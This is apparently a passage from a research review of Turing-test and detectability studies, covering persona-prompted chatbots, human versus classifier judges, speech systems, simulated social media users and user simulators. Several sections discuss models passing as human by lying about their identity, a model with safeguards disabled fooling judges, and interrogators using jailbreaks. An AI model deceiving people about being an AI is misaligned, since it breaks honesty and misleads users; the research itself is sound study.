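A perfect imitation would win about half its games, because interrogators would have no way to tell it from a human. With GPT-4.5 using the persona, interrogators responded to real differences between the model and the humans but usually drew the wrong conclusion from them. If they had reversed every choice, they would have been right 73% of the time. The AUROC bound given earlier also limits accuracy in choosing between two independent conversations. Under that bound, 73% accuracy requires a total variation distance of at least 0.26.

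Reversing every choice is not a practical way to detect AI. Participants received no feedback after each round, so they could not have discovered that their instincts were misleading them. Reversal also works only against agents that win more than half the time. Against ELIZA, an interrogator who reversed every choice would be right in 23% of games.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can rely on a real difference between human and machine answers but interpret it the wrong way round. To separate real similarity from poor judging, the study collected written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges saw one human and one machine answer to the same story, and had to find the human answer on some trials and the machine's on others. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's. When GPT-4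 itself was the judge, it leaned towards the longer answer in both tasks. This was correct when it had to find the machine's answer, but it made GPT-4 do much worse than chance when it had to find the human one. Persona-prompted GPT-4.5 may have had a similar effect on people, who take slang and typing errors as signs of a person even when a machine produces more of them than people do.

In the same study, human judges missed differences that a simple classifier could detect. Using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, the classifier separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%, so the newer model's answers were closer to people's but still easy to tell apart. More than 3,800 people took part as judges across two series of experiments, one for each model. Their sensitivity, a statistic for which 0 means guessing, was 1.10 when they had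 to pick the human answer over GPT-4's and only 0.27 against GPT-5's. GPT-5 as the judge reached 2.01 on the latter task. These were written answers to set questions, so the figures may not carry over to chat.

Jones and Bergen's transcripts provide direct evidence for chat. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned the 557 games that Hasan and colleagues had used into a test for automatic judges. The commercial AI-text detector GPTZero picked the right witness in 89% of games, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%, compared with 54.6% for the original interrogators. In games against a persona, the interrogators were right 40% of the time. The persona also misled the two language models, whose accuracy fell below 60%, but GPTZero's accuracy held up.

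GPTZero was right in only 59% of ELIZA's games, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero recognises statistical patterns typical of language models, which ELIZA's hand-written rules do not produce. They also warn that the best-performing AI judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have trained on those models' output. Even so, the conversations that fooled people contained enough information to identify the machine most of the time.

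Jones and Bergen interpret the high win rate differently. If both witnesses were people, one might win regularly because of their personality or writing style, and nobody would call the winner inhuman. They think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's mental model of a person, or departs from their model of an AI. On this view, a machine can beat real people at the test much as it can write better code than most of them. This interpretation coherently explains what interrogators reward, but it means the test no longer measures indistinguishability, since a person who won 73% of such games would also be distinguishable from the other participants. The human witnesses were also not coached, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

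### Judging one partner at a time

In most earlier experiments, the interrogator talked to a single partner and judged whether it was human. A 50% win rate is harder to interpret in this two-party design because interrogators can lean towards one answer. If they suspect everyone, machines and people will both score low, so a machine's win rate should be compared with how often real people pass.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators on Prolific judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22%, and real people only 67%. Jones and Bergen attribute the low figure for real people to rising expectations of AI, since making sense in conversation no longer shows that a partner is human. GPT-4's 54% was not significantly different from 50%, so they reported that it had passed. But real people were judged human significantly more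 often than GPT-4 was. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4s, those interrogators would have been right 56.5% of the time, the average of 67% for people and 46% for GPT-4.

The conference version of the paper, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a second study with undergraduates, who judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people to be human 71% of the time. With the plain prompt in the later three-party test, GPT-4o won only 21% of its games. The studies differ in both prompt and design, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone, but it shows that the same model can get very different results.

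The questions that helped interrogators also seem to have changed. In the 2024 study, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, well above average. Such questions were among the least useful in the three-party games with newer models.

### Speech

The success of persona-prompted models in text has not carried over to voice, at least in the systems of 2025. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a speaker and reply aloud. The systems included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded conversations with them, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long. In an online game, 397 people listened to these and to human conversations, and made 2,968 judgements about whether the speaker was human. None of the systems passed. Listeners took the machine for a person between 7% and 31% of the time,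 depending on the system, and recognised real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

To find out why, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The systems came close to people in remembering what had been said and keeping to a logical thread. They were weaker in rhythm, stress and emotional expression, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly took a breath. Poor voice synthesis was only part of the problem. Synthetic voices reading scripted dialogue also fell short of real people, but they fooled listeners more often than most of the interactive systems did.

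The researchers discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine, as well as many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate. Both decisions should have made the machines harder to detect, which makes their failure more convincing. However, the listeners heard short recordings and could not ask questions. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar group. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in text.

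### Imitation across six tasks

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, covers conversation and five other tasks: describing images, associating words, naming the main colour of a picture, listing the objects in it, and predicting where people look. The Harvard-led team collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. In most of the tests, a judge saw one answer or transcript and labelled it human or machine.

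Human judges were right 57% of the time on image captions and conversations and 53% on word associations. Simple classifiers trained on labelled answers did better on most tasks. In conversation, the classifier was right about 66% of the time from single sentences, even though the human judges had read the whole exchange. People and classifiers also disagreed about which chatbots were convincing. In conversations between two machines, people labelled Blenderbot, an older chatbot, human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they labelled the speakers human in conversations between two people, but Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect.

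Much of the classifiers' advantage came from training. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on only as many labelled examples as a group of human judges had seen with feedback, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations. Conversation classifiers tested on an unfamiliar chatbot did slightly worse than people. The comparison therefore suggests that the machines' answers contain usable clues, but it does not show that software is inherently the better judge.

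Skill at a task also barely predicted success at imitation in the study. GIT, an image-captioning model, scored higher than its rival BLIP on the usual accuracy metrics, but judges were more likely to mistake BLIP's captions for human ones. Large general-purpose models were no better at passing for human than some older captioning systems. A less accurate model can still seem human if it makes mistakes a person might make, such as taking a half-hidden dog for a wolf. However, the direct comparison covers only captioning, and one of its accuracy metrics is BLEU, the word-overlap score that performed very poorly on dialogue. Some of the weak relationship may therefore come from flaws in the metrics.

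In a live test, judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 side by side identified them correctly every time, while the accuracy of people who only read conversations had been close to chance. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed that it was an AI by giving this as its reason for refusing a question, and its reply times and lengths differed from those of people typing on phones. When the researchers replaced it with Llama-3-70B and disabled the model's safeguards, the judges made some mistakes but became more accurate as the conversation went on.

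Rathi, Bergen and Jones found almost no advantage in questioning the agent live. Their live interrogators were right 64% of the time and their transcript readers 60%, which was not a significant difference. This time both groups were students from the same pool, so the 16-point gap in the earlier study by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues probably came more from who was judging than from the format. Live questioning may matter mainly when a question can push the agent out of its role. GPT-3.5 was easily pushed out of it, and in Jones and Bergen's games the rare interrogators who tried nonsense or jailbreaks were the most accurate. If so, most people who chat politely with a well-prompted model gain little from choosing their own questions.

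### The case for the test and its limits

Jones and Bergen favour the test partly because ordinary benchmarks use fixed questions that a model may have memorised, whereas an interrogator can ask anything and pursue an apparent weakness. The results also indicate what people currently regard as human. Few interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, so Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures human-likeness more than intelligence.

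Jones and Bergen argue in their 2024 paper that the laboratory test probably underestimates how well machines can deceive people. Participants know that their partner may be a machine, and their only task is to find out, whereas people online are usually thinking about something else. Jones and Bergen also raise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's worry that machines that pass as people, which he called "counterfeit people", could devalue real contact as counterfeit money devalues a currency. If the concern is deception, a win rate above 50% is more alarming than an exact tie, even though it means that the imitation is less faithful.

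The short conversations limit what the test can establish. Fifteen minutes is enough for many customer-service chats or a fraudster's first approach, but not for a friendship or a long-running scam. A persona that is convincing for 22 messages may contradict itself over several weeks. Jones and Bergen found no link between the number of messages and accuracy in the 15-minute games, and they propose tests lasting an hour or more.

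The judges were also strangers to the witnesses and had no training, feedback or reward for being right. This is realistic for a dating site or an internet forum, but not for a message supposedly from a relative, where the reader can ask about shared memories. The students' better results suggest that even a shared campus helps. Training might help as well, but when Zhang and colleagues told judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Their 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, and in some studies of written text, experienced readers have been far more accurate than those experts.

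The test also rewards lying, and Jones calls it "a game about lying" for the models. A chatbot that truthfully answered "Are you human?" would lose most of the games in which the question came up, however natural the rest of its conversation was. Training a model to admit to being an AI would therefore lower its win rate, even though most users would welcome the change. Zhang and colleagues saw the reverse when they replaced GPT-3.5 with a model that had its safeguards off and the judges began to make mistakes. Turing at one point has a man and a machine both pretend to be women. That would be fairer to the machine because both witnesses would have to lie, but its score would still depend on how well it deceives. A low win rate for a simulated patient or a test user, whose human partners know that it is a machine, may therefore reflect honesty about its identity rather than unrealistic conversation.

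## Social media replies judged by classifiers and by human readers

Large experiments on real social media users raise ethical problems, so social scientists simulate online communities to study, for example, whether ranking posts differently would make discussions less hostile. Two studies from November 2025 tested how realistically language models can play the users. Pagan and colleagues judged the replies with a trained classifier and concluded that machine-written ones were still easy to distinguish from human ones. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) used human readers and concluded that language models could write convincing discussions. Nicolò Pagan co-wrote both papers, and neither treats the other's result as a mistake.

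### The computational Turing test

Pagan and colleagues collected replies by users of X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. They had nine open-weight language models write one-sentence replies to the same posts, each imitating the user who had originally replied. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth had 70 billion. In the standard set-up, the prompt included a description of the user's interests and style, which GPT-4o had written based on that user's other replies.

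The team's "computational Turing test" measures detectability, similarity of meaning and a set of interpretable features. Detectability is the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for such tasks. The team trained a separate classifier on each model's replies and averaged the results of three runs.

For similarity of meaning, they compared each machine reply with what the real user had written. A separate program converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two vectors a and b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

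similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Two replies with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated replies score close to 0.

To identify what distinguishes machine replies from human ones, the team trained another classifier, a random forest, on simple, interpretable measurements such as word count, average word length, number of emojis and toxicity, and checked which ones it relied on most. They also compared how often people and machines used words from 194 categories of topic and emotion.

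In the standard set-up, the BERT classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, which requires a total variation distance of at least 0.7. Replies on X were the hardest to detect. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, were harder to detect than instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. Pagan and colleagues suggest that this further training makes a model's writing more regular in style. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones, but the team tested only one model of that size and none of the leading commercial models.

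Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms, and the models also differed from people in how they expressed emotion. The instructions may have made the models easier to detect, because they had to answer in one sentence and the real users did not. Word count was one of the stronger clues on Bluesky and Reddit.

Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies more human-like. Including the description of the user made almost no difference compared with a bare request for a reply. Ten examples of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training on replies from the platform (fine-tuning) had mixed effects. With the best combination of methods for each base model, the classifier's accuracy was mostly between 75% and 85%.

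As a last step, each model wrote 20 replies to every post, and Pagan and colleagues kept the one that a random forest rated most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. They report an overall accuracy of 70% to 80% after optimisation.

After these changes, average word length became the strongest clue to AI authorship on all three platforms, and toxicity remained a strong clue on X and Reddit. Hashtags and emojis became weaker clues on X once the models had examples to copy.

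### Sounding human without saying the same thing

The prompts that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar to what the real user had said. Median similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. Pagan and colleagues also tried a second way of choosing from the 20 candidate replies, keeping the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The table gives the median similarity for both methods.

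| Reply used | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best prompt, most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best prompt, closest to the real reply | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Choosing the reply closest to the human one greatly increased similarity, but it did not consistently make the replies harder to detect. This method also can't be used in a real simulation, where there is no human reply to compare with.

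Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching a person's meaning are competing goals, but their results suggest that the two are largely unrelated among a model's candidate replies. Selecting for each goal separately led to the same reply 5% to 10% of the time. Random choice would give 5%, and opposed goals should give less. Choosing the most human-looking reply also left similarity in meaning about the same as with the best prompt and no selection, which suggests that the loss of similarity came from the prompts.

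A developer who improves an agent's detectability score cannot assume that the agent now says what its human counterpart would say. Hathidara and colleagues likewise found that the version of a user simulator that a judge preferred more often was slightly less similar to the real user.

Low similarity is also hard to interpret by itself, because two people who reply to the same post often say different things. The same problem made BLEU unsuitable for dialogue. Judging how far a score of 0.2 falls short requires knowing how similar two human replies typically are.

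### Real Reddit discussions and their imitations

Bouleimen and colleagues tested whole discussions, using 16 Reddit posts from December 2023 about everyday subjects such as food, sport and relationships. The models were unlikely to have trained on posts that recent. For each discussion, the researchers kept the order of who replied to whom but replaced every human comment with a model-written one of about the same length. A fresh copy of the model wrote each comment, given the post and the machine-written comments so far.

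The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The prompt specified a casual Reddit style and discouraged habits typical of assistants, such as agreeing with people and reassuring them. It did not assign personas.

Readers from Prolific saw the real discussion and an imitation side by side, with the same usernames and profile pictures, and picked the one they thought was human. Each reader judged six pairs, which ranged from 1 to 16 comments. A technical fault left out the two discussions about films. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the team had 1,205 judgements from 203 readers.

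The readers were right 61% of the time and mistook the imitation for the real discussion the other 39%. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the imitation and 56% when Llama did, a significant difference. Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% exceeds the 30% error rate traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. But guessing in a paired test would give a 50% error rate, and with this many judgements, 61% accuracy is clearly better than guessing.

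Bouleimen and colleagues found that readers' accuracy did not improve steadily as discussions got longer. According to their regression, a typical reader was right about 60% of the time against GPT-4o with one comment, 75% with eight and 66% with sixteen. The figures for Llama were about 49%, 66% and 55%. Only the improvement at eight comments was statistically significant. The team suggests that readers lose focus in long discussions, which would explain why the extra evidence did not help them.

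The team also asked readers how they had recognised the AI users, and analysed the answers of the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time. More than four in five mentioned style, including excessive formality and a lack of humour. About a fifth said that the AI users lacked personality or agreed too much, even though the team had prompted the models not to express agreement. Length was mentioned by 14%, and some complained of wordiness, although the team had matched the word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues think the AI replies may have contained less information in the same number of words.

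These 58 people may have been lucky rather than skilled. If all 203 readers had a 61% chance of being right on each pair, about 51 of them would still get at least five out of six. The 58 people's comments are a useful list of what readers notice, but the study cannot show that these clues separate good judges from lucky ones.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two results are compatible because the readers' 61% in a paired test requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.12, and the true distance could be much larger.

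The BERT classifier had also trained on labelled replies from the model it was judging, while the readers had no labelled examples. When Zhang and colleagues removed this advantage, people did about as well as classifiers on conversations.

Training on a large pool of replies also lets a classifier combine weak clues within a single reply, much as a judge can combine verdicts on many messages. If nine independent features, such as word length and punctuation, each indicate the right source 60% of the time, a majority vote among them will be right about 73% of the time. Real features overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but combining weak clues is how a classifier can reach 70% to 80% accuracy on replies that look ordinary.

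The two studies also used different models and tasks. Most of Pagan and colleagues' models were far smaller than Llama 3 70B, and they had to imitate particular people, often in political arguments. Bouleimen and colleagues' models could write as any Reddit user, on less heated subjects, and the length of each comment was fixed in advance. Any of these differences could have made Bouleimen and colleagues' comments harder to detect. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the judges would require having both kinds judge the same texts.

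### Both judges on the same replies

Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues made such a comparison a year earlier in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024). Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful post. The team collected about 15,000 replies by Reddit users and 14,000 that other researchers had paid crowd workers to write. They generated 54,000 more with Meta's Llama 2, using four methods. A BERT classifier and two research assistants then tried to tell the human replies from the generated ones. The assistants judged a random sample of 100 replies from each source.

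| How Llama 2 produced the replies | BERT classifier's accuracy | Human readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reply to a prompt | 99% | 96% |
| Several replies, with software selecting one | 99% | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning towards a desired outcome | 100% | 94% |
| Fine-tuning on existing counterspeech | 86% | 55% |

The classifier and the human readers almost agreed on the first three methods. Llama 2's replies were long, polite and generic, and often ended by encouraging constructive dialogue, so people could recognise them without a classifier. Fine-tuning removed these obvious signs, and the readers' accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier still did well. The gap between human and classifier verdicts therefore depends partly on how well the replies imitate human writing.

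The two assistants agreed on 94% of the replies in the fine-tuning comparison, but they were right only 55% of the time. They must have made the same mistake on roughly 40% of the replies, probably because they relied on the same misleading clues. For the fine-tuned replies, the high agreement shows only that the assistants had the same idea of how a machine writes, although Song and colleagues took it as a sign that the task was easy.

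Some of these mistakes involved human replies. Crowd workers often used stock phrases, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", that the assistants had trouble telling from machine text. In the fine-tuning comparison, they labelled about half of the human replies as machine-written. Ordinary Reddit users were ruder than the crowd workers, but their replies were more specific to the post. A human-likeness score for counterspeech will therefore depend on which group supplies the human examples. Bouleimen and colleagues criticise an earlier GPT-3 experiment, in which readers were right 59% of the time, for using comments by crowd workers as the human examples instead of comments by real Reddit users.

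In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared readers and classifiers on short posts about controversial subjects, written in the style of X. The 250 readers were right 61% of the time about posts by the standard GPT-4o and 54% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model on real posts. A classifier trained on each version's output did better, scoring 99.9% on the standard model's posts and 72% on the fine-tuned model's.

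That advantage disappeared when classifiers trained only on the standard GPT-4o's posts had to judge the fine-tuned version, on which they did no better than guessing. Researchers validating their own simulation can always train a classifier on its output, but a platform trying to catch someone else's bots usually can't, and it may do little better than an ordinary reader. Pagan and colleagues' result is good evidence that the replies differ from human ones, but not that a platform could detect them in practice.

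Fine-tuning made text more human-like in both of these experiments, whereas Pagan and colleagues found mixed effects. The starting model may explain the difference. In Pagan and colleagues' study, fine-tuning mainly helped instruction-tuned models, which had more of an assistant's style to lose, and often made base models easier to detect. A result from Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, fits this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, working in its assistant format, to reply to English and German posts on X. Their best classifier was worse at recognising the fine-tuned replies than replies from the same model with only a prompt. Its score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.64 in English and from 0.83 to 0.69 in German. They did not use human judges.

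### Readers who know what to look for

The people in most of these studies had no special experience of machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that readers with such experience did much better. They paid people to read non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by language models given the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing identified 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five who often used them for writing identified 93% and wrongly flagged fewer than 5%.

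The five experts judged 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had tried to disguise, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one article. No one had trained them or told them which answers were right. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram, a commercial product, did as well.

Both groups looked at vocabulary, but the inexperienced readers took almost any unusual or elaborate word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected people to have better grammar than machines, but the machines' grammar was better. Despite their poor results, they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the experts' 4.4.

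Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One expert caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of another 30 written under instructions to avoid known signs of AI writing. This expert took informal language as evidence of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of it. The others relied on different clues, such as unnatural quotations or sentences that always listed three items, so the majority verdict remained correct.

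Russell and colleagues found their experts by noticing one reader who did very well and recruiting four more with similar habits. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but five people are too few to show how common this skill is. The researchers make no claims about social media posts, and an article contains far more evidence than a one-sentence reply.

Larger studies of ordinary readers can easily miss people who are good at recognising machine writing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants, who on average could not distinguish human from machine writing. But participants who reported more expertise in the subject were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), so an average near chance does not mean that every reader was guessing.

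Experienced readers can also identify short AI-written texts well if nobody has tried to disguise them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters were fairly good at spotting AI-written survey answers. The paper attributes this mainly to respondents not trying to hide their use of AI, and predicts that the method will become less reliable. Song and colleagues' assistants did similarly well until they had to judge replies from fine-tuned models.

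Researchers thus cannot treat "human judgement" as a single measure to compare with a classifier. Bouleimen and colleagues' 61% comes from paid volunteers who each read six pairs without feedback. People who write with language models every day might do much better on the same Reddit discussions, but no one has yet tested a panel of them.

### Which differences matter

Pagan and colleagues argue that human judgement is too imprecise to validate simulations. It is subjective, hard to apply at scale and too lenient, because readers who find a reply plausible may overlook differences in emotion and style. The results on fine-tuned replies support this argument, since readers were near chance on text that classifiers could still distinguish from human writing. Using expert readers may partly solve the problem, but Russell and colleagues paid about $2 for each judgement, and a large simulation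 can produce many thousands of replies.

A difference that no reader notices may not matter when the purpose is to affect readers. If psychologists want to study how people behave in a simulated discussion, for example, the result depends on the participants' own impressions, so a slight excess of long words will probably not change it.

The argument is less convincing when no person reads the text. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), the latter of whom also co-wrote Pagan and colleagues' paper, propose a different standard, operational validity, meaning whether a simulation reproduces the mechanisms it is meant to study. They observe that many studies check whether synthetic posts resemble real ones on the surface, which is arguably irrelevant unless the algorithm under test uses those surface features. How and when users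 react to one another matters more. Larooij and Törnberg are no more willing to rely on human judges, so their argument counts against Turing tests judged by either classifiers or people.

If researchers are testing a feed that promotes posts with many replies, it matters a great deal whether simulated users reply to the wrong posts, but not whether they use slightly longer words than real users. If they are testing a filter that hides toxic posts, simulated users who are too polite will produce too few posts for it to hide, and the results will be misleading. Pagan and colleagues found that toxicity was one of the hardest differences to remove. An accuracy of 75% could come from differences that affect the experiment or from ones that don't, so the interpretable part of their test may be more useful to a researcher than the overall accuracy.

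Human readers can also notice some of these important differences. Those in Bouleimen and colleagues' study noticed that the simulated users agreed with one another too much, which would be a serious fault in a study of political polarisation. A classifier might use the same clue, but we could not tell that from its accuracy alone.

Readers' judgments also depend on what they know about the person behind the text. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers found simulated replies about as plausible as the real person's, or more so, but people who knew that person preferred the real replies. The samples were tiny (five strangers and seven acquaintances), but the result fits Pagan and colleagues' finding that a reply can sound human without saying what a particular user would have said.

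Some researchers nevertheless use classifier accuracy as a general measure of realism. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), which compares set-ups for simulated social networks, uses a BERT classifier as its only realism metric and treats harder-to-detect threads as probably more realistic. With about 150 test threads per simulation, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points, so small differences between set-ups may be noise. Even a large improvement could come from more natural punctuation while the simulated users still agreed too readily. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers should also state and test their assumptions about which information each agent receives and how agents interact, because neither classifiers nor human readers can check these from the finished text.

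## Simulated chatbot users scored by a commercial AI-text detector

Chatbot developers also simulate users, because an assistant that answers single exam questions well may do badly in a conversation, where people leave things out, change their requests or lose patience.

The usual user simulator is another assistant, such as GPT-4o, instructed to act as a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this makes the test too easy and overstates how well the assistant being tested works. People reveal what they want gradually, type as little as they can and sometimes phrase requests confusingly. Models trained to be helpful instead write complete, orderly requests, go along with the assistant's suggestions and rarely end a conversation.

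### UserLM-8b

In October 2025, Naous and colleagues introduced UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes the user's side of a conversation. They trained it on WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. They removed near-duplicates but kept most of the conversations. GPT-4o summarised in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM-8b learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the user had stopped.

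The summaries had to be vague because the simulator repeated what it was given when a summary was complete, and developers could not direct it towards a task without one. The team also found that a base model learned to predict users' messages better than an instruction-tuned model did. This is consistent with Pagan and colleagues' finding that base models' social media replies were harder to detect.

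In several tests, UserLM-8b behaved more like a user than assistant models prompted to play one. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

### What a naturalness score of 80 means

To measure what they called naturalness, Naous and colleagues used Pangram, the commercial AI-text detector that had matched Russell and colleagues' expert readers. For each simulator, they sampled 2,000 opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens (roughly 40 to 150 words) and averaged Pangram's estimates of how likely it was that a person wrote each one. Real users' messages, from the separate PRISM collection, averaged 90.2 out of 100. UserLM-8b averaged 80.2, and GPT-4o averaged 3.3 even though its prompt had asked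 for short messages and occasional typing errors.

These figures are neither accuracies nor win rates. An average of 80 could mean that Pangram gave every message about 80, or that it gave four-fifths of them 100 and the rest 0. But they do set a lower limit on the total variation distance between human and simulated messages. For any score between 0 and 1,

TV ≥ |average score of human messages − average score of simulated messages|.

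Leaving aside sampling error, the distance is therefore at least 0.87 for GPT-4o and at least 0.10 for UserLM-8b. Prompted GPT-4o was clearly very different from real users. The low bound for UserLM-8b could mean that it was close to them or that Pangram missed most of the difference.

Pangram may have missed a lot of machine-written text because, as Naous and colleagues point out, detectors focus on the text that assistants write, which is the most common kind. If Pangram mainly recognises assistant style, a high score shows only that a message lacks that style, and a message can lack it without resembling anything a user would write. UserLM-8b's high score therefore does not establish that the model has learned to write like a user, although Naous and colleagues take it as evidence of this. GPTZero similarly missed ELIZA's text in Hager and colleagues' test.

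### The same simulator a year later

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (October 2026) retested UserLM-8b and tested its successor, UserLM-2.0. The team included two of the original model's creators. They used a newer detector, Pangram-4, and trained their own discriminators, one on conversations from many simulators and the others each specialised in a single simulator. All scores below run from 0 to 100, where higher means more human.

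| Judge | Real users | UserLM-8b | Prompted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2025 | 90.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Pangram-4, 2026 | 85.1 | 40.2 | 8.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Discriminator trained on many simulators | 84.3 | 23.9 | 3.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Discriminator trained on the simulator it judged | 96.4 | 12.7 | 0.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

UserLM-8b itself had not changed, but its Pangram score halved. At least four things about the test were different.

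- **The detector and its score.** The 2025 figure is an average likelihood that a person wrote the message. The 2026 figure is the average fraction of the text that Pangram-4 classed as human-written.
- **The text.** In 2025, Pangram read one opening message at a time. In 2026, the researchers joined a user's messages together until they passed 100 words, or used all of them if the conversation was shorter. Pangram-4 could therefore pick up clues from later messages.
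- **The real users.** The human messages came from PRISM in 2025 and from WildChat in 2026. UserLM-8b had trained on WildChat, so this change should have worked in its favour.
- **The tasks.** Gul and colleagues included equal numbers of tasks with one to seven separate requirements. UserLM-8b convinced at least one of the three judges in 76% of conversations with one requirement, but in only 29% with seven. It would probably have scored higher on simpler tasks.

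Because all of this changed at once, the effect of each change can't be isolated. Another simulator, USP, fell from 77.7 to 39.3, almost the same drop as UserLM-8b's, which suggests that the test caused both drops rather than anything specific to UserLM-8b. Real users' scores fell by only five points, so the new test did not lower all scores equally.

Real users still ranked first, followed by trained simulators, with prompted assistants far behind, but the gap between real users and trained simulators was larger. In 2025, Naous and colleagues described UserLM-8b as scoring only slightly below real users, whereas the 2026 Pangram scores imply a total variation distance of at least 0.45. The specialised discriminator probably raises this lower bound to about 0.84, enough for a judge to be right 92% of the time. The figure is approximate because the real users' score of 96.4 is an average over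 all the specialised discriminators. Some of the increase may come from reading more text, since differences accumulate over a conversation.

Training a detector on the simulator's own output made a large difference, as it had for Pagan and colleagues' classifiers. Pangram works on any text without new training, but it was the most lenient of the judges Gul and colleagues used on UserLM-8b.

### Short messages and errors on human text

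Both research teams had to work around detectors' need for a certain amount of text, because chat users often write very little. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that 29% of people's messages in customer-service conversations had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. A minimum of 50 tokens excludes such messages. Joining messages together keeps the words but hides how the user divided them up. A simulator could therefore get a good Pangram score without ever writing very short messages.

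Pangram also makes mistakes on human text, although the averages do not show how many. If a developer counts every message scoring below 50 as machine-written, each human message that fails falls more than 50 points short of a perfect 100. The average shortfall in 2025 was 9.8 points, so fewer than 20% of human messages can have failed, and the share could be close to zero. The same calculation for the 2026 scores gives an upper limit of about 30%.

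Some of the lost points may come from text the detector was right to flag. People paste text into chatbots to have it checked or shortened, and some of that text comes from another chatbot. A researcher who had labelled every user's message as human would count those flags as mistakes.

Russell and colleagues' near-perfect result for Pangram does not settle its error rate on chat, because it came from full-length articles.

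### Whose writing is the standard

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found bias against non-native English writers in detectors that are now old. Later detectors have shown that this bias is avoidable, but the newer results for Pangram do not show whether it has the same bias. Russell and colleagues used journalists' writing, and the human scores of 90.2 and 85.1 are averages over all users, which could hide lower scores for second-language writers.

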